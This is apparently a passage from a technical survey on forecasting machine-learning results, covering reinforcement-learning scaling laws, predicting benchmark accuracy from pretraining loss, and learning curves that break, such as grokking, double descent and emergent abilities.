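A straight line has only a level and a slope, so both are easier to predict from other runs. Shen and colleagues tried to predict them from the pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning. They used chess because they could repeat all of training with little compute. They trained their models first to predict moves from human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally on puzzles with reinforcement learning. An attempt at a puzzle earned a reward only if every move was correct.

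The main analysis used 36 runs. The starting models had 20 to 680 million parameters and different amounts of pretraining. For each run, Shen and colleagues fitted a line to the pass rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, strong models were already near their ceilings, which made their slopes misleadingly small.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 at the smallest reference compute and 0.99 at the largest. The slope went up with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and slightly with model size. Together these give the formula

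R = f(L) + g(N, T) log10(C/Cref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. The function f is an exponential that falls as L rises, and g is a linear function of log N and log T. The shape comes from other runs, as it does when an exponent is borrowed from earlier models. In this case the level also comes from other runs, so the forecast needs no prefix.

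To test the formula, Shen and colleagues removed one run at a time, refitted f and g to the other 35, and predicted the removed run's whole curve. The root-mean-square error was 1.0 point of pass rate when they used the measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they first predicted the loss from N and T with a Hoffmann-type law.

Those errors are small partly because many of the curves were nearly flat. With predicted losses, a horizontal line at a run's own average score would have fitted more than half the runs better than the formula did. Such a line can't be used as a forecast, because nobody knows the average in advance, but its better fit suggests that the formula is better at predicting how high a run's scores will be than how much they will improve.

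When Shen and colleagues left out every run of one model size and fitted the formula to the rest, the typical error in predicting the omitted runs was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model. Only the last case involved predicting a larger model than any used in the fit, which is what a developer would usually need to do. They treat 4.8 points as the least error to expect beyond 680 million parameters.

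Only the 20-million-parameter models had runs long enough to level off, so only their ceilings could be estimated. The ten estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for better pretrained models. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning per run for usable estimates.

A smaller experiment suggests that the pattern extends beyond chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. Since all 14 came from one model size and one main run, the experiment can't show whether the formula would predict the results of a different model.

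### Twice the compute in mathematics, coding and planning

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid and the log-linear law directly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding tasks. They fitted both laws to data up to step 200, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute.

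Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often almost impossible to tell apart, and a forecaster could not have chosen between them by how well they fit. After that, the better law depended on the training data. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run that included coding began to level off, so the log-linear forecast became increasingly too high, and the sigmoid predicted most test scores and the average score more accurately.

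The forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics benchmarks, where both runs stayed close to the fitted forecasts up to twice the compute. Khatri and colleagues had forecast performance on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks, some on subjects not covered in training. Performance on separate benchmarks is closer to what developers want to know, but forecasting it adds a source of error, because skill at the training problems may not carry over. In the experiments with ScaleRL, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out problems was still rising.

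Average scores were easier to forecast than scores on single benchmarks because the ups and downs of different benchmarks partly cancel. *EdgeBench* (2026) measures the same effect for scores plotted against hours of interaction with an environment instead of training compute. The error of its sigmoid fits fell steadily as the number of tasks in the average rose from 1 to 134. An accurate forecast of an average can therefore hide large errors in the forecasts for individual skills.

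The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the forecasts. For the run on mathematics alone, the sigmoid for the MATH500 benchmark had a ceiling of 1.000, the highest value the fit allowed. The sigmoid for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, had the same ceiling and a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values describe the shape of the fitted curve and are not limits on what the model could reach.

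The fitted ceiling can depend heavily on how compute is measured. In the run that included coding, the model solved 36.7% of LiveCodeBench at step 200. The fitted ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps, so the predicted remaining gain was about 12 points or about one. If GPU-hours were exactly proportional to a power of the number of steps, both fits would give the same ceiling, because changing the unit would affect only B and Cmid. The relation in these runs was close to a power law, but small departures from it were enough to cause this difference.

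## Predicting benchmark scores rather than loss

Developers compare finished language models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. To predict these scores from a forecast of pretraining loss, developers must convert the loss into a share of correct answers, and this conversion adds error even when the loss forecast is accurate.

### Why loss does not settle the score

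Many benchmarks are multiple choice. A common way to score them is to measure the model's loss on each answer and count the question as correct if the right answer has the lowest loss. The score therefore also depends on the loss on the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%, while a larger model gives them 15% and 16%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.90, but the larger model gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies the probability on wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast.

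The loss on the right answers alone is easier to predict. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections of text and code and measured this task loss on 11 benchmarks. It followed the training loss L smoothly:

L_task = K (L − E)^κ + E_task

E and E_task are the floors of the two losses, and K and κ are fitted. On many benchmarks κ was below 1, so equal reductions in training loss brought larger and larger reductions in task loss. Accuracy is less regular, because it can stay at chance until the loss falls to a certain level.

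### From loss to accuracy in two steps

The usual method first forecasts the loss, often with the Hoffmann law, and then maps the loss to accuracy with a logistic curve:

Acc(L) = c + (u − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − Lmid)))

The lower limit c is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% for questions with four options. The upper limit u is at most 100%, Lmid is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two limits, and k sets the steepness of the curve. This is an S-curve like the one for reinforcement learning, but its input is loss instead of compute, so models of different sizes and training lengths can share one curve.

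An error in the loss forecast changes the predicted score most in the middle of the curve. The next table uses a fit from *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) for HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday events. The fit has limits of 26% and 99%, a k of 12.74 and an Lmid of 0.77, with the loss in bits per byte of answer text. In each row, the loss forecast is 0.02 too high.

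| Real loss | Forecast loss | Real accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 1.10 | 27.4% | 27.1% | 0.3 points |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 67.1% | 62.5% | 4.6 points |
| 0.52 | 0.54 | 96.1% | 95.3% | 0.8 points |

The same error in loss produces an accuracy error about 15 times as large in the middle of the curve as near chance. The rest of the curve is also hard to predict from weak models, because scores barely above chance fit a high ceiling and a low one about equally well. The reinforcement learning sigmoid has the same problem before its midpoint.

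### The GPT-4 forecasts of 2023

The best-known early forecasts of benchmark scores are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI extrapolated them from smaller finished runs, not from the start of GPT-4's own learning curve.

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with 10,000 times less compute. GPT-4's actual loss was very close to the fitted curve.

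OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems in which the model writes short Python functions. This forecast went directly from compute C to the score, without a loss in between:

−mean of log(pass rate) = α C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. A rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% changes its logarithm as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so small models can show progress that an ordinary average would hide. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the formula covers only problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts.

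OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and OpenAI says most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. The report plots only the third-easiest group and gives no figures for the forecast errors. OpenAI had not forecast GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67%.

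In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Ladders of small models

Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-step method on individual benchmarks. Their targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. To forecast the targets' scores, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models on the same mix of data. The ladder combined four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. The larger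 target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model.

For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann law to the ladder models' final task losses. For the second, they fitted a logistic curve to about 1,400 checkpoints. Mid-run checkpoints are safer to use here than in a forecast of loss, because they fell on the same curve as the final ones. They also added an artificial point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, which keeps the fit from failing on noisy benchmarks that are hard for the small models. All eight fitted ceilings were 99% or 100%. They did not fix the lower limit at chance, and for ARC-Easy it was 35%, although chance is about 25% because most questions have four options.

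| Benchmark | Questions | Error in loss, 7 billion | Error in accuracy, 7 billion | Error in accuracy, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0% | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 4.3% | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 11.7% | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
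| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.3% | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 13.3% | 8.0 points | 10.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 7.0% | 10.4 points | 11.1 points |

The steepness of the logistic curves explains some of the differences. At its steepest, the CommonsenseQA curve moves by about 0.5 points for each 0.01 of loss, while the HellaSwag curve moves by 2.3. A large error in loss on CommonsenseQA therefore had little effect on the predicted score. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was good but the conversion to accuracy was not. With only 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so some of the error may be due to chance.

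Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking in advance how much the task loss varies over the last 10 checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, including two they had set aside as too noisy, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy for the smaller target. But without one noisy benchmark, Winogrande, the correlation calculated from the published figures falls to about 0.33.

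They also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It predicted accuracy better in the second step, but its values cover such a narrow range that even a tiny error in the first step changes the forecast a great deal. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. With this loss, the final error on MMLU rose to 9 points for the smaller target and 10.4 for the larger. On the two ARC benchmarks, loss on ordinary web text worked much better than task loss, with errors of 0.9 to 2.5 points, but it worked worse on MMLU and HellaSwag.

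The ladder also has to be large enough. When Bhagia and colleagues used only about 0.1% of the smaller target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. With the full ladder, they forecast a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa to within 3 points.

### Forecasting MMLU from the target's own checkpoints

A ladder does not work if the small models score no better than chance. This happens on MMLU when the prompt lists all the options and the model has to answer with a letter. In this format, both targets stayed at chance early in training, then improved abruptly, and then more slowly.

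Bhagia and colleagues therefore fitted the logistic curve to checkpoints from each target model's slow climb. They used steps 170,000 to 450,000 of 928,000 for the smaller model and steps 50,000 to 150,000 of 596,000 for the larger. Combined with the task loss forecast from the ladder, these curves predicted final MMLU accuracy to within 0.3 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

This is a forecast from a prefix, covering one benchmark with extrapolation ratios of about 2 and 4. Bhagia and colleagues do not claim to have registered it before the runs ended, nor do they compare it with a last-value forecast, which may have done well during a slow climb. Someone making the same forecast during training would have to recognise that the abrupt rise was over.

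### How often a simple law holds

Forecasting an average of many benchmarks is easier, as it was for reinforcement learning. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, forecast the average error rate on 17 tasks from the loss on web text:

Err(L) = ε − m e^(−γL)

In this formula, ε is the error rate of a model that guesses. The formula matches the logistic curve near chance, where accuracy rises almost exponentially as the loss falls. It has no separate ceiling on accuracy, so it suits models whose accuracy is still well below a ceiling.

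Forecasts for models with 6.9 billion parameters took one-twentieth of the compute needed to train one such model. On three different training sets, the forecasts of the average error rate across tasks were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the actual value. Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate, and those for HellaSwag were off by 26% to 82%. The forecast of the average also depended on which models were used in the fit. Leaving out the largest one raised the 0.05% miss to 10.64%.

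*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues chose their 17. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved nearly linearly after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, had no trend, or rose abruptly.

The 39% doesn't measure how often logistic curves succeed, because Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped improvement as irregular on the grounds that it is hard to extrapolate. The set also includes tasks that Gadre and colleagues had left out because none of their small models scored at least 10 points above chance, so some of the missing trends may appear in stronger models.

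The trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on web text, models trained on one text collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, than models trained on another. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. The test format and other details matter too. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options.

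Keeping the pretraining data fixed removes part of this problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data have similar capabilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

### NeuNeu

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no simple family of curves can describe all benchmarks. They trained a network called NeuNeu to forecast the rest of an accuracy curve from its beginning, much as Adriaensen and colleagues had trained LC-PFN. But LC-PFN learned from simulated curves, and NeuNeu learned from real language models. It has 19.5 million parameters and two inputs:

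- the accuracies observed so far on one benchmark, with the amount of compute between readings
- the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to each of 256,000 tokens of validation text

The last compute gap in NeuNeu's input sets how far ahead it forecasts. For example, if the input is an accuracy of 50%, an accuracy of 60% after one more unit of compute, and a final gap of five units, NeuNeu forecasts the accuracy five units after the second reading. It outputs five quantiles, and the median serves as the forecast.

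The second input keeps information that an average loss discards. Two checkpoints can have the same average loss even if one is moderately good at predicting every token and the other is very good at common tokens but poor at rare ones.

The training data came from DataDecide, a public collection of language models and their checkpoints. Hu and colleagues used six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 pretraining data sets. That gave 144 runs, each evaluated on 66 benchmark tasks, for a total of 9,504 accuracy curves. While training the network, they randomly removed 40% of the readings, which produced more examples and taught the network to handle missing data.

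In the tests, NeuNeu received the first 20% of a new run and forecast the other 80%. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws fitted separately to each task. The next table gives the errors in percentage points for four benchmarks, with one column for a version of NeuNeu that receives only the accuracies.

| Benchmark | Logistic law | LC-PFN | Accuracies only | NeuNeu |
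|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws an advantage by supplying the true average loss at every later checkpoint, so the laws' predictions had no error from forecasting the loss. But NeuNeu had the advantage of using the new run's own accuracies, which weren't an input to the logistic laws. If a run scores 3 points above the usual curve from the start, NeuNeu can carry that difference forward, which a logistic law can't do.

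This difference in information matters a lot, because the version of NeuNeu given only the accuracies achieved about 90% of the total improvement. Access to the prefix can't fully explain the improvement, though, because LC-PFN was given the same accuracies and did only about as well as the logistic laws overall. Training on real language-model curves probably helped too. Hu and colleagues did not test a last-value forecast or a logistic curve shifted to match the prefix, either of which would have shown more clearly how much the network itself adds.

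### New model families

Hu and colleagues also tested NeuNeu on five Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters) and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines transformer layers with an older type of layer. None of these models was in NeuNeu's training data, and NeuNeu again had the lowest error. The logistic laws' error was about four times as high on these models as on new DataDecide runs that differed only in their random seed.

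That failure is weak evidence against how Bhagia and colleagues use logistic curves. Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid had different pretraining data from the runs used to fit the laws, so the same loss may not correspond to the same accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues avoid this problem by training the small models in their ladder on the target model's data.

When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 of the 66 tasks from NeuNeu's training, it still forecast them better than logistic laws fitted directly to those tasks. Given the first 20% of two runs, it also correctly predicted which would finish with higher accuracy in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws.

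### One formula or a learned shape

A logistic curve can only rise as the loss falls, so it can't describe a task like Hindsight Neglect, where scores first fall and then recover. The irregular tasks that Lourie and colleagues found support Hu and colleagues on this point. But many benchmarks do improve steadily from guessing towards a perfect score, and the logistic shape is a reasonable constraint for those. A logistic curve can also produce a forecast before the large run starts, while NeuNeu needs the first fifth of that run.

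The published errors don't show which method is better. Bhagia and colleagues forecast final scores at up to almost 600 times the compute of their largest ladder model. NeuNeu extrapolated by at most a factor of five, and its average error includes checkpoints soon after the prefix, where forecasting is easiest. Errors are easier to trace in the two-step method, because a forecaster can check the loss and the conversion to accuracy separately.

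Greater flexibility does not solve the problem of noisy benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ out of their main tests because it was too noisy, and it was also the hardest of the ten main benchmarks for NeuNeu to predict. NeuNeu's error on BoolQ was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for a forecast that always predicted the average accuracy of the training runs.

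## When the curve changes shape after the observed part

Power laws, sigmoids and curve shapes taken from smaller models all extend a pattern already present in the observed part of the run. Some later changes are planned, such as the drop in loss at the cooldown, and a forecaster can build them into the formula. Others arise from the way a network learns, and the measurements before them may look ordinary. A forecast can then be accurate for a long time and fail suddenly, as with the reinforcement learning recipes that collapsed partway through training.

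### Four kinds of change

In double descent, the error falls, rises and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues reported this shape in 2021 for translation models of increasing width. The bend is in the scaling curve, and each run's learning curve may still be smooth.

The same bend can appear as the number of training examples grows. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, trace it to 1989, in a linear classifier whose error peaks when the number of examples is about equal to the number of measurements per example. The classifier divides by the spread of the data in each direction. Near the peak, some of the estimated spreads are tiny and inaccurate, so dividing by them magnifies the mistakes. More examples improve the estimates, and the error falls again.

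In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later in the same run learns a rule that works on new ones. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied it on SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The models took between 1,700 and 115,000 steps to generalise, depending on the learning rate. Until then, the training curve doesn't show whether a model that has memorised everything is about to generalise or never will.

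A model can also gain an ability abruptly during a run while its average loss falls smoothly. One example is induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured it in public checkpoints of five Pythia models. After 1.07 billion tokens, all five had almost no ability to copy from repeated random sequences, but by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they copied well. The smallest model later lost much of this ability.

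The last kind is overfitting on repeated data. When a run passes through the same data many times, the loss on new data can fall and then rise as the model memorises details that do not carry over. Suppose that after x passes the loss is

L(x) = 2.00 + x^(−0.5) + 0.01 x^0.5

where the last term is the effect of memorisation. The readings are 3.01 after one pass, 2.52 after 4 and 2.29 after 16. A power law with a floor of 2.09 goes exactly through all three, because the fit mistakes the early effect of memorisation for a higher floor. It forecasts a loss of 2.13 after 256 passes. The real loss reaches its minimum of 2.20 after 100 passes and is back up to 2.22 after 256.

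### How common badly behaved curves are

The largest counts come from much smaller models and curves of error against dataset size. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained more than 20 standard learning methods on 72 carefully chosen data sets, with 25 repeats for each curve. They called a curve ill-behaved if it rose significantly anywhere or if its improvement sped up where it should have slowed down. Of all the curves, 14.3% were ill-behaved, 7.1% ended with significantly higher error than at some earlier point, and 4.4% had a temporary peak.

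The figure is only 8.1% in an older version of the collection, which has a quarter as many dataset sizes per curve, making short bumps easy to miss. Up to 5% of curves could be false positives in the worst case, so the newer figure is clear evidence of a problem but the older one is only weak evidence.

The rate of ill-behaved curves depends heavily on the learning method. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 27.9% for simple neural networks and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Putting all the input measurements on a standard scale eliminated most of the neural networks' ill-behaved curves but helped few other methods. Power-law fits had a typical squared error more than ten times as large on ill-behaved curves as on well-behaved ones.

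All these data sets are tabular, and the curves do not follow training over time, so the 14% is not an estimate of how often a language model's learning curve changes shape. It does show that a monotone curve family is a poor default for some methods, even on ordinary data.

### A power law with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve family that can bend. On logarithmic axes, the gap between a power law and its floor is a straight line. Their law joins several such lines:

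y = a + b x^(−c0) Π_i (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i f_i)

Here y is the loss or error, x is the quantity that grows, and the product Π_i has one term for each break i. The parameters are:

- a, the limit that y approaches, which for a loss is the floor
- b, the height of the first line
- c0, the exponent before the first break
- d_i, the value of x at which break i happens
- c_i, the change in the exponent at break i
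- f_i, the width of break i, with smaller values making it sharper

The term for a break is almost exactly 1 when x is far below d_i and close to (x/d_i)^(−c_i) when x is far above it, so passing the break changes the exponent by c_i. A negative c_i flattens the curve, and the curve rises if the sum of the exponents so far drops below zero. Double descent therefore needs two breaks, one where the rise begins and one where it ends. With no breaks, the formula is the usual power law with a floor. Each break adds three parameters, so a curve with two breaks has nine.

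Caballero and colleagues compared this law with four older formulas on 72 image tasks and 20 language tasks, with performance plotted against the amount of pretraining data. They fitted each formula to the smaller amounts and tested it on the larger ones. The broken law had the lowest error on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula had the lowest error on 14% and 10%. In one ImageNet test, the typical error was about 13% for a power law with a floor and 0.7% for the broken law. The extra flexibility did not always help, though. With one network on Caltech101, another image dataset, the error was roughly 20% for the broken law and about 14% for the power law.

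In most of these tests, the fitted data already include the region around a break. The results show that the law can continue a curve through a bend that has begun, which the older formulas often could not do.

One test tracked the loss of a small transformer over training steps as it learned to add four-digit numbers. The forecast was accurate, but each loss value was an average over more than 600 runs. Such an average can be smooth even if the loss jumps in every run, so the test provides little evidence about forecasting a single run.

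### Why a prefix can miss a break

How much of a coming break is visible depends on its width. The next table shows how much a break with c = 0.3 reduces the gap between the loss and its floor, compared with the same curve without the break.

| Position | Reduction of the gap, f = 0.2 | Reduction of the gap, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of d | 0.00006% | 2.8% |
| Half of d | 0.18% | 11% |
| At d | 4.1% | 19% |
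| Twice d | 19% | 28% |
| Ten times d | 50% | 51% |

For the sharp break, (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.1^5, or 0.00001, when x is a tenth of d. The term is then (1.00001)^(−0.06), which differs from 1 by less than one part in a million. When x is ten times d, the term is about 0.5, so the break has halved the gap.

If the gap is 0.5, the effect at a tenth of d is 0.0000003. It reaches 0.001, the difference that Luo and colleagues saw between random seeds, only at about half of d. A prefix that ends at a tenth of d therefore fits a c of 0.3, 0 or −0.3 equally well, and no fitting method can distinguish them from those readings. By ten times d, the gap would be half what the plain power law predicts if c is 0.3, equal to it if c is 0, and double if c is −0.3.

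The wider break does affect the curve before d. But between d/100 and d/10, raising the exponent by about 0.01 would have nearly the same effect, so anyone fitting that stretch would probably mistake the start of the break for a slightly steeper power law.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they plotted performance on four-digit addition against the number of training examples. The curve breaks at about 415 examples. Although each point averaged more than 1,000 runs, they could forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Their largest set had 1,008. When they repeated the test on a simulated curve with no noise, the fit still needed points up to 415. Averaging more runs would therefore have allowed an earlier forecast, but not one from well before the break.

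They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. Even after a sharp break has passed, readings from before it are often useless, so they suggest leaving those readings out of the fit, much as forecasters leave out the first steps of a run.

### Fitting several inputs at once

The broken law has one input, so a forecaster needs a new fit for every dataset size or learning rate. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended it to several inputs that vary together, such as model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. For a loss with no upper limit, their law has the form

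L = a0 + P + 1/(Q + 1/a1)

P and Q are built from broken power laws in all the inputs, and a0 is the floor. P falls as the model learns, but it also contains terms that grow when a setting such as the learning rate is too high. The last term represents overfitting. As the model repeats the same data, Q shrinks and this term grows towards its limit, a1. The point where the loss turns upward can depend on model size and the amount of data, which a formula with one input cannot express.

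An earlier formula for repeated data, which Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023, counts U different tokens seen R extra times as

U (1 + k (1 − e^(−R/k)))

tokens of new data, where k is a fitted constant. Each repeat adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds (1 + k)U. Repetition can therefore become useless in this formula but never harmful, so the predicted loss levels off and does not rise. On the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues released, the unified law forecast the held-out losses with a typical error of 0.8%, against 6.2% for the 2023 formula.

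The same comparison included a broken law that takes several inputs but lacks separate terms for overfitting and harmful settings. Its error was 2.0%, even though with enough breaks it can approximate any curve the unified law can produce. The unified law's advantage therefore comes from the restrictions on its shape. Across all the main tests, the unified law was best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks.

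The unified law still needs readings near a break to forecast it. In a puzzle called sparse parity, a network receives 40 bits and has to learn which 4 of them determine the answer. The loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred steps and then drops. The unified law forecast the drop only when some of the readings used for the fit were close enough to each break, and the same was true in a simulation without noise. With several inputs, however, those readings can come from other runs, such as those of models that reach the break sooner.

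### The dispute over abrupt gains

Researchers disagree about whether sudden gains on a task are real. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are absent in small models and appear once models reach a certain scale. By their definition, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, models score no better than chance up to that scale and well above chance beyond it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of score can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A forecaster who tracks p instead of the score sees steady progress.

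Some jumps remain after such a change of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored mid-run checkpoints on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. Both measures are continuous, and the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Like accuracy, both improved markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score had also been falling earlier, but that doesn't necessarily mean progress, because a model can lower its score just by becoming less sure of itself. A confident wrong answer scores close to 2, while spreading the probability evenly over four options scores 0.75.

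*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists more tasks with jumps under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and translation from French. It also questions a test that researchers have used to show that emergence is rare. The test requires the total improvement to be 100 times the median difference between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a ratio of 8.5, so the test does not count the jump from 20% to 90% as emergence.

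A third explanation is chance variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that had learned to handle longer numbers and models that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. Someone who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump at whichever size first happened to produce a success.

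The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so the scoring rule does not explain them. Chance does not fully explain them either, because no model succeeded below a minimum size, and the second cluster appeared abruptly at that size.

They found the same pattern in a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They made 80 copies, randomly reinitialized the last layers of each, and continued training on a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. A model three times as large consistently reached 25%. Resetting part of a trained model is only a substitute for training 80 models from scratch, but the clear split in a real language model makes the explanation more plausible.

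These explanations can all be right about different tasks, and they call for different forecasts. If the scoring rule causes the jump, forecasting a continuous score and converting it is enough. If outcomes depend on the seed, the forecast should be a probability of success, since the average may be a score that hardly any run gets. For example, if 30% of runs reach 80% accuracy and the rest reach 5%, the average is 27.5%. If there is a threshold in the loss, the forecaster has to learn its position from other models, because the prefix does not contain it.

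### Signals before the change

A better metric can show early progress that accuracy hides, as OpenAI's average log pass rate did on HumanEval. It helps less when nothing measurable about the task improves until shortly before the jump, so researchers have looked for signs of the jump inside the network.

In grokking, the overall size of the parameters often shrinks as a network moves from memorising to generalising, but *ILDR* (2026) points out that this usually happens during the transition or after it, so it may come too late to serve as a warning. Xu used a measure of how much the order of training examples matters. It compares the results of taking a step on batch A and then one on batch B with the results of taking them in the opposite order from the same starting parameters. If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference.

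On SCAN, this measure rose sharply before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and on a second task it did so in all 15. In further experiments, changing the training to strengthen the effect made grokking come sooner on both tasks, and suppressing the related updates delayed or prevented it. The measure therefore seems connected to the cause. It is much less clear that it can predict the date. Xu fitted the warning time on SCAN as

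warning time = 0.149 T^1.18

where T is the step at which the model generalises. By this formula, a run with T = 10,000 gives its signal at about step 2,180, and so does a run with T = 22,000. The signal alone cannot tell them apart. At T = 115,000, the formula even gives a warning time longer than the run.

Almost every run in these experiments grokked, so the experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests another internal signal on runs that never grok, but on only 12 of them. Even no false alarms in 12 runs would be compatible with a true false alarm rate of 20%.

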